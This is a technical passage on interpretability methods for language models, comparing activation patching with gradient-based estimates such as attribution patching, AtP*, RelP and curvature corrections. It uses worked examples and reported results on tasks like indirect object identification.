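Authors use these names differently. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" keeps the treatment at its reference value, so it is the PIE above, and Vig and colleagues follow Pearl. The definitions above are those in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), and *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) uses "natural" the same way. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses just "indirect effect" for the output of the normal run minus that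 of the patched run.

The word "pure" can also mislead. Neither the noising effect nor the denoising effect is inherently purer, because swapping the labels "clean" and "counterfactual" turns one into the other with its sign reversed. A paper should state which input the model was processing and which supplied the activation.

### Running a patching experiment

Many of the findings about activation patching come from a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, identified 26 attention heads that do most of this task in GPT-2 small. A patching experiment has five steps:

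1. Choose pairs of clean and counterfactual inputs with the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up. Changing the second "John" to "Mary", for example, makes "John" the right answer.
2. Choose a measure of the output.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save its activations.
4. Run it again on one of the inputs, replacing one component's activation with the saved value from the other, and let the later layers recompute.
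5. Record the change in the output, repeat for every component, and average over many pairs.

A head's effect on individual pairs can differ greatly from its average effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across 1,000 pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

**The output measure.** The usual choice is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a language model assigns to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For this task,

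$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John}) = \log\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})}$$

GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". A head that raises the logits of all names equally has no effect on this measure, which is appropriate if the aim is to find out how the model chooses between the two names. The same head would look important if the measure were the probability of "Mary".

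Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested denoising on this task with a counterfactual run in which "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03. A patch could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03 on average, and the effect of one of two known harmful heads was too close to the average effect to be detected. With the logit difference, which has no such floor, they detected both.

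The logit difference has its own weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out. If the counterfactual run strongly favours "John", a patch that merely damages the model makes the two names more equal and seems to help. Zhang and Nanda rescale the result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

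If the logit difference between the two names is 3 on the clean input and −3 on the counterfactual input, a patch that makes the names equally likely scores 0.5 without restoring any information about which name is correct. Examining the two logits separately reveals the problem.

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the clean and counterfactual inputs. The table, adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda, shows how the choice of names in the counterfactual input changes what an experiment traces when the clean text has the pattern "John and Mary … John".

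| Counterfactual names | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Everything relevant to the task |

The choice of which names to change can determine whether patching finds the most important heads. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the final name in the text, patching missed most of them. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every version of patching found all three.

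To measure a component's effect, earlier researchers often replaced its activation with zero. Wang and colleagues note that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may depend on the activation's usual average. Setting it to zero can therefore disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task, much as a black patch can in an image. Wang and colleagues instead used the activation's average over texts with three unrelated names, which removes information about the names but keeps information about the grammar. However, the component may never produce that average value on any real input.

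Another approach adds random noise to the vectors that represent key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a different word, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The largest effect of patching a group of middle layers in GPT-2 XL was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps, so whether those layers seemed to hold the fact could depend on the method.

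Noise also disrupts the model's normal operation. On clean texts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the attention pattern stayed the same with the roles reversed, but when they added noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring a set of earlier heads that influence the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only 49% after noise. These results favour using real activations from a matched input, although Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

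### Patching the example model

Suppose the four-feature model $f = 0.1 + 0.5\cdot\min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.3\cdot x_3$ has one mediator per input, $m_1$ to $m_4$, each of which passes its feature on unchanged. The model outputs 0.9 on the clean input, which is all ones, and 0.1 on the counterfactual input, which is all zeros.

| Mediator | Noising (NIE) | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
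| $m_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $m_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| $m_3$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| $m_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the first steps of a deletion test and an insertion test, applied to components instead of features. Like a redundant feature in those tests, $m_1$ has no effect while its partner is present and its full effect when the partner is absent. The third mediator has the same effect either way.

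Noising $m_1$ and $m_2$ together lowers the output by 0.5, although noising either alone has no effect. The noising effects add up to 0.3 and the denoising effects to 1.3, while the total effect is 0.8. Averaging the two columns gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0, the same scores as integrated gradients. Averaging works here because components interact only in pairs, but it can fail when three or more interact.

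Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient. When either of two components is enough to produce the output, as with $m_1$ and $m_2$, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. The results are reversed when the output needs both components. Necessity and sufficiency depend on the chosen pair of inputs, so "necessary" is too strong a word for a component that matters only on one kind of text.

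Patching can also distinguish the two networks that compute the middle term differently. Only one of them has a branch that computes $\min(1 - x_1, x_2)$. With a counterfactual of all zeros, that branch outputs 0 on both the original and counterfactual inputs, so patching it has no effect. If the counterfactual instead sets only $x_1$ to 0, the branch outputs 1 on the counterfactual. The network still outputs 0.9 on both inputs, so the total effect is zero, but denoising the branch lowers the output to 0.4.

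Noising the branch raises the output to 1.4, which the model never produces for features between 0 and 1. Each activation came from a real input, but no real input produces this combination. Using real activations makes unnatural internal states less likely but does not rule them out.

### When noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show when the interaction should be large. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so information can always bypass any single component. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the component's clean and counterfactual outputs, and $\delta_B$ the same difference for everything that bypasses it. If $\Psi$ is the final output as a function of the stream, then

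$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

The matrix $\nabla^2\Psi$ contains the second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describe how curved the function is. $\bar{H}$ is the average of this matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the stream in the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs produce similar activations or when the later layers are nearly linear between them. It is zero if the effects of the component and its bypass are additive, as they mostly are in transformers compiled from short programs.

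In the example, setting every feature's counterfactual to 0.5 removes the interaction for $m_1$, but only because noising and denoising then both give zero. Agreement between the two methods therefore does not show that either has found everything that matters.

In real models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by average noising effect and again by average denoising effect. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

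| Task | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The subject-verb pairs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, while the pairs with unrelated names change every name. Closer inputs gave closer rankings, which fits the formula. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the best comparison is between the two versions of the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Only the counterfactual changed between them, and the correlation fell from 0.919 to 0.509.

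As with attribution maps, two rankings could have a low rank correlation and still agree at the top. For the indirect object task, at least, the effects of individual heads show that the rankings disagree about some important heads.

### Backup heads in the indirect object task

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying. They called the eight with the largest direct effect on the output "backup name movers", and suggested that the model had learned this redundancy because parts of the network were randomly switched off during training.

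Backup heads make the main heads look less important under noising, just as $m_2$ hides the effect of $m_1$. The compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so the original component still had a visible effect.

The table gives Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements for five heads, with three unrelated names as the counterfactual. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the units are logit difference.

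| Head | Role | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 | 0.481 | −0.368 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repeated name | 1.082 | 0.020 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers away from the repeated name | 1.214 | −0.021 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the score of the right name | −1.249 | −1.614 | 0.365 |

Denoising ranks L9H9 first among all 144 heads, but noising ranks it twelfth. L8H6 ranks first under noising and 133rd under denoising. Much of this difference comes from the counterfactual text, which contains neither "Mary" nor "John". The clean activation of L9H9 already carries the name "Mary", so inserting it raises that answer directly. The activations of L5H5 and L8H6 help direct the name movers' attention, but redirecting attention cannot retrieve the right name from a text that lacks it.

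A negative interaction does not show which other components a head is redundant with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effect of noising a pair or group with the sum of the separate effects:

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = \mathrm{NIE}(A \cup B) - \mathrm{NIE}(A) - \mathrm{NIE}(B)$$

For $m_1$ and $m_2$ in the example, this is $0.5 - 0 - 0 = 0.5$. A positive value means that each has a larger effect once the other is gone.

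A single head's interaction with the rest of the model is a clue to its role, but a negative interaction doesn't reliably identify a backup head. L10H10 and two other backup heads had negative interactions, but noising the name movers changed their effects by at most 0.02. L10H2 had a much weaker interaction of −0.074, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were noised. These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who selected the backup heads by their direct effect on the output and used average activations for their knockouts.

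The effect of noising a group can be even further from the sum of its members' effects. Noising the 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when it is, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been noised, because they then push towards the wrong name.

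### Using the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that ranking components on the denoising effect alone removes the interaction but creates different errors. Ranking by the noising effect puts all nine heads that detect or track the repeated name in the top 26, while ranking by the denoising effect includes only L5H5, at rank 19. Choosing more similar inputs also reduces the interaction, but when the names are swapped, even the noising ranking leaves L5H5 and three related heads out of the top 26.

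They conclude that the interaction is a feature of how the model works and that researchers should report it as a diagnostic. A large value means that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model, so ranking components one at a time may miss some of the mechanism. This seems right, and because the two inputs are symmetric, neither ranking is more correct than the other. Reporting both effects takes only one extra patched run per component and pair of inputs.

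Finding the components responsible for an interaction takes far more computation. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and many more larger groups. Even testing components one at a time can be impractical, since each needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use gradients to estimate the effects and patch only the most promising components.

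## Checking gradient estimates against measured effects

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching from a gradient, for every component at once. Let $m$ be a component's activation on the clean input and $m'$ its activation on the counterfactual input. $Y(m)$ is the output as a function of that activation, with the clean input unchanged. Activation patching runs the model to find $Y(m')$. Attribution patching uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope at $m$ in a straight line:

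$$Y(m') \approx Y(m) + (m'-m)^\top \nabla Y(m)$$

The estimated noising effect is therefore $(m-m')^\top \nabla Y(m)$. If $m'$ is zero, this is gradient times input, applied to an internal activation instead of a pixel or token. The estimate of a denoising effect uses the gradient from the counterfactual run.

The gradient estimate takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for all components. Activation patching takes the same two forward passes plus one more for each component, or 146 forward passes per pair of inputs for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

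Underestimates are a more serious error than overestimates when researchers patch only the components with the largest estimates, as Kramár and colleagues do. Patching shows which of those components were overestimated, but researchers miss any component whose estimate was too low for it to be selected.

### The estimate in the example model

Suppose the second mediator of the four-feature model is 0.4 on the clean input and the others are 1. The middle term is $0.5\cdot\min(1,\, m_1 + m_2)$, and the sum of 1.4 exceeds the ceiling of 1, so the output is still 0.9. Patching $m_1$ to 0 reduces the sum to 0.4 and the output to 0.6, an effect of 0.3. The gradient for $m_1$ at the clean point is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

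Integrated gradients gives the right answer if only $m_1$ changes. As $m_1$ falls from 1 to 0, the slope is 0 until $m_1$ reaches 0.6 and 0.5 after that, so the average slope is 0.3. The match is exact because integrated gradients satisfies completeness. However, this calculation needs several gradients for each component, so it takes more computation than patching the component.

The version that takes less compute moves all the mediators together. It gives $m_1$ a score of 0.36 and $m_2$ a score of 0.14, while patching them one at a time gives 0.3 and 0. More steps would not bring the scores closer to the patching results, because the scores divide the pair's joint effect of 0.5 between the two mediators.

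### How closely the estimates match

In an early comparison, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found a weak match between estimated and measured effects. Their paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to estimate the effects of connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimates accounted for 27% of the variation in the measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531. The researchers concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

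The slope is weak evidence of overestimation. In an ordinary regression, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the ratio is about 1.02, and the estimates were spread out about as much as the measurements. With equal spreads, noise alone would produce a slope near 0.5. Individual connections with large errors provide better evidence. When Syed and colleagues moved these gradually from the clean to the counterfactual activation, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate of change overstated the total change.

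The match also varies a lot between types of component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates with measurements for eight language models on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts, with the two names swapped. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.979 for the outputs of attention layers but 0.195 for the outputs of MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention. In GPT-2 Large, the MLP correlation was 0.006.

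Similar models can also give very different results. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi tested two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing words with synonyms, changing "left" to "right" or deleting the whole instruction. They then estimated how much each layer's attention output affected the error in the predicted movements, and checked some layers with activation patching.

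| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The p-value reported for π0.5 implies about 60 data points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.33 for the Pearson correlation. Even the top of that range would be too low for the estimates to replace measurements. Some estimates were much too small, and others had the wrong sign. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four layers were slightly positive, at 0.0002 to 0.0013, but the effects measured by patching were strongly negative. Without the reversed directions, the Spearman correlation rose to 0.25 and the Pearson correlation barely changed.

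Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers between the patch and the output. This fits the large errors in the early layers of π0.5, but doesn't explain why the estimates were so much better for GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in many ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that generates movements, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

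The output measure can cause failures too. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching can't be used with the KL divergence between the original and patched predictions. This divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient at the clean point is zero. Squared error, which Wulff and Cangelosi used, has a similar weakness when the predictions are already close to the target. This may have made some of their estimates too small, although they used the same measure for GR00T N1.7.

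### Saturation and cancellation

Much of the error in attention layers comes from the softmax, the function that turns a token's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes to the scores have almost no effect. As with the ceiling in the example, the gradient is then close to zero even though a larger change can still move the weight to another token.

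Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP*, deals with this by recomputing the softmax exactly for patches to queries and keys, the vectors whose match determines how much one token attends to another. For each query or key, it calculates the attention weights that would result from the patch, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the output with respect to them. The method uses a linear approximation only for the part of the model after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less extra computation than two forward passes.

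The analogous fix in the example would be to calculate the change in $\min(1,\, m_1 + m_2)$ directly. Patching $m_1$ lowers this term from 1 to 0.4, and multiplying the change by the remaining slope of 0.5 gives 0.3.

Errors can also be large when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

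AtP* reduces this risk with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the layer that carries the negative effect gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. GradDrop divides the sum by 11 instead of 12, because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0, and the result is 0.1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible.

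GradDrop needs as many extra backward passes as the model has layers, or about half that if the program reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs of inputs, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one pair.

Some underestimates may remain after both changes. To bound their size, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that AtP* ranked low. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, then use a statistical test to calculate how large the biggest missed effect could be. The method assumes that the effect of patching a group is roughly the sum of the separate effects, so it is less reliable where components interact strongly.

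### Replacing the gradient with propagation rules

RelP keeps the attribution patching formula but changes the backward pass. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that divides the output among the inputs of each layer in turn. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own standard deviation, and RelP treats that standard deviation as a constant. The GELU activation function, which many MLP layers use, is $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP treats $\Phi(x)$ as a constant too, so the backward pass uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

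The table gives correlations with activation patching for four of the eight models.

| Model | Attention, gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, gradient | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
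| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP was better in every case but one, the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, and it was much better for GPT-2 Large. But for Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. All the results come from one task with templated sentences, so they don't show whether RelP works as well elsewhere.

Pearson correlations depend heavily on the largest values. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small has a large effect, and the gradient estimates it badly. A few such errors could largely explain a correlation near zero, even if the other estimates were reasonable. Correlations are also unaffected by scale, so a method could still score 1 if every estimate were twice the measured effect.

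We can apply the idea behind these rules to the ceiling in the example by treating the ratio of $\min(1,\, m_1 + m_2)$ to $m_1 + m_2$, which is 1/1.4, as a constant. The scores for $m_1$ and $m_2$ are then 0.36 and 0.14, the same as with integrated gradients when all the mediators move together. This removes the false zero for $m_1$, but it gives $m_2$ a positive score even though patching $m_2$ alone has no effect.

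### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a paper from June 2026, try to estimate the error itself. Write $\delta = m' - m$ for the change in activation, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the output at the clean activation, called the Hessian. The Taylor expansion then continues as

$$Y(m') - Y(m) = \nabla Y(m)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

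Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. The correction adds the $H$ term, which measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. A second backward pass can compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without building the full matrix.

For the function $Y = m^2$, moving $m$ from 1 to 0 changes the output by −1. The gradient predicts −2 and the correction adds 1, so the corrected estimate is exact. For $Y = m^5$, the true change is also −1, but the gradient predicts −5 and the correction adds 10, which gives +5. The correction can therefore make the estimate worse when the activation changes by a large amount. To prevent this, Zhang and Wang also divide the change into $K$ smaller steps and correct the estimate for each one. If the second derivatives change smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

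The table shows their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of measured effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact in which a random word has replaced one of the words.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
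|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | not run |

The five-step correction worked very well in the top two rows. On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on the indirect object task, much as it does for $m^5$.

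In the factual results, integrated gradients had an error of 64% after ten steps, which is puzzling. Zhang and Wang applied the method to one head at a time, so with enough steps it should match the measured effect exactly, as it did in the example. Either the output changes very abruptly along the path, or the estimate and the measurement differ in some other way, such as numerical precision or the token positions they cover. On the indirect object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.77% with about 40, which also suggests that something other than curvature is involved. Plotting the output along the path for a few of these heads would show whether the change is abrupt.

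Zhang and Wang argue that the curvature comes mainly from the layers after the component, not from the component itself. For MLP neurons, the second derivative of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang conclude that earlier fixes such as AtP* are incomplete because those fixes correct only local curvature. The evidence about neurons is convincing, but it doesn't show that recomputing the softmax helps little with queries and keys. Their comparison also leaves out AtP*.

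#### The reliability score

The same second-order term gives a warning about which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla Y(m)^\top\delta|}$$

A value near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the correction is as large as the estimate. For $Y = m^2$ above, the score is 0.5. They screen all components with attribution patching and correct only those whose score is above a threshold.

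One success was a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small that detects repeated names. Its measured effect was the seventh largest, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The score is a rough guide overall. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged the estimates for 40% of the heads and neurons. The flagged estimates included 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. This implies that about 16% of all estimates and about 3% of the unflagged ones had errors this large, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

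Even with the one-step correction, the approach can miss an effect. In the example model, the gradient and the second derivative for $m_1$ are both zero at the clean point, so the correction adds nothing. Zhang and Wang set the score to infinity when the estimate is zero, which flags $m_1$ but also $m_4$, a mediator with no effect. Their theory assumes a smooth function, so it does not cover the example, where the ceiling has a sharp corner.

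On GPT-2 small, correcting only the components with a score of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute, by Zhang and Wang's count. It isn't clear that this saves compute in practice. The score already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has computed it can add the one-step correction with no extra compute. As Zhang and Wang describe the method, scoring a component also takes more compute than measuring its effect. Each score needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes one forward and two backward passes, while patching the component gives the exact effect in one forward pass.

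The more promising use of exact measurements may be to correct the remaining estimates. Zhang and Wang mention a follow-up method called Guided-AP, which patches a small number of components, learns how the estimates tend to go wrong, and adjusts the estimates for the rest.

### Estimates of something else

A mismatch with activation patching doesn't always mean the estimate is wrong. When $m_1$ and $m_2$ are both 1, the estimate of zero for noising $m_1$ alone is correct, and the joint effect of noising both is a different quantity.

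Attention has the same kind of redundancy. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call it attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with value 1, and a weight of 0 to a third token with value 0. If one of the first two loses its attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the other, and the head still outputs 1. If both lose their scores, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0.

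The gradient with respect to attention score $j$ shows why redundancy hides the effect:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the attention weight of token $k$ and $g_k$ is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If all the tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, every difference $g_j - g_k$ that matters is zero. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 cases of this per input, on average, depending on the model and dataset.

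Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass in three ways to estimate joint effects. It recalculates the softmax with more evenly spread weights, holds the layer normalisation scale constant, and halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If the weights in the example were 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, spreading them out would raise the formula's value for either of the first two tokens from about 0.010 to 0.042.

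Edin and colleagues explain the halving with a product. If the factors are $4X$ and $5X$ and $X = 3$, the product is $12 \times 15 = 180$. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a change of 360, so halving it gives the right answer. Halving makes the estimate worse for a component that supplies only a small part of $X$. Lowering $X$ from 3 to 2.9 reduces the product by 11.8, while the gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts 6.

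Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. This is a good reason not to use GIM in place of patching heads one at a time, but as Zhang and Wang say, it isn't evidence against using GIM for its stated purpose. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right target only when a change would affect all the redundant parts together.

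#### Direct contributions to a reward

A score can also differ from a measured effect because it covers only some of the routes to the output. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training chatbots. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, to which every layer adds its output, so one can divide the score exactly into a direct contribution from each layer. Nadaf compared the size of these contributions with the effects of noising 64 attention and MLP layers, using a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt.

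For a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, the Spearman correlation in the Skywork reward model was −0.445. The last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions (5.60 for the final one), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching had the largest effects in the first two MLP layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). For the pair that differed in correctness, attention layers in the middle of the model had the largest effects. The average correlation over three such pairs was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for the other model, ArmoRM. These averages are very uncertain because there was only one pair per quality.

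Some disagreement between direct contributions and patching effects is inevitable, because an early layer can strongly affect the reward by changing what every later layer computes, and its direct contribution leaves that out. Nadaf attributes the small patching effects of the late layers to redundancy, with other parts of the model compensating for the patch. That can't be the main reason for the final MLP layer, since no later layer is left to compensate. The two measures may disagree there because a direct contribution is relative to zero, while patching compares the layer's outputs on two responses. If the final layer adds about the same amount to the reward for both responses, patching it will change little.

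The large early effects also call for caution. Patching the first MLP layer changed the reward by 30.31, while the average reward difference between helpful and less helpful responses was 6.4. The two responses are different texts whose tokens don't line up as they would in a matched pair, so swapping an early layer's activations between them may simply disrupt the model.

#### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

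Scores for a different model are the furthest from a measured effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed worked with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a model's internal activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to something recognisable in the text.

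Xie and Al-Moubayed used a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained two classifiers to predict from the features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifiers. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last token, and measured how this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

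The table gives Spearman correlations over 116 features. "Importance" compares the sizes of the scores and effects, and "direction" takes their signs into account.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.278 | −0.046 |

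SHAP gave a weak indication of which features mattered and almost no indication of whether they raised or lowered the output. For the neural network, the correlations among SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, far higher than the correlation of any of them with steering.

How Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the scores probably explains much of the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, the SHAP score of feature $j$ on one sentence is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average over 100 background sentences. They averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset, which gives the weight times the difference between two sample averages. The sign of that difference is largely random. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.50 in the background and 0.48 in the test sentences gets a score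 of −0.04, even though it always pushes the classifier towards "positive". The raw weights avoid this problem, which fits their much better correlation of 0.410.

Scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of effects better than averaged scores did, but not well enough to be useful. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features one at a time, the signed effects had a correlation of 0.144 with SHAP scores from the same sentence and −0.311 with the averaged scores.

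Part of the remaining gap may arise because SHAP was explaining a classifier that learned which features predict sentiment, while steering measures which features GPT-2 uses to choose between two words. A feature can predict sentiment perfectly without affecting that choice. Measuring each feature's effect on the classifier's own output would separate errors in SHAP from differences between the classifier and GPT-2.

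## Scoring rankings of internal components on a shared benchmark

Comparing gradient estimates with patching results grades each component's score separately. Researchers usually want a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do a task when the values in the rest of the model are replaced. A method can score single components well and still choose a poor set. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests the set as a whole. Its circuit localisation track builds circuits of increasing size from the top of a method's ranking and measures how closely each one reproduces the full model's behaviour. MIB evaluates rankings of internal components, not input maps.

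### Tasks, counterfactuals and the hidden test set

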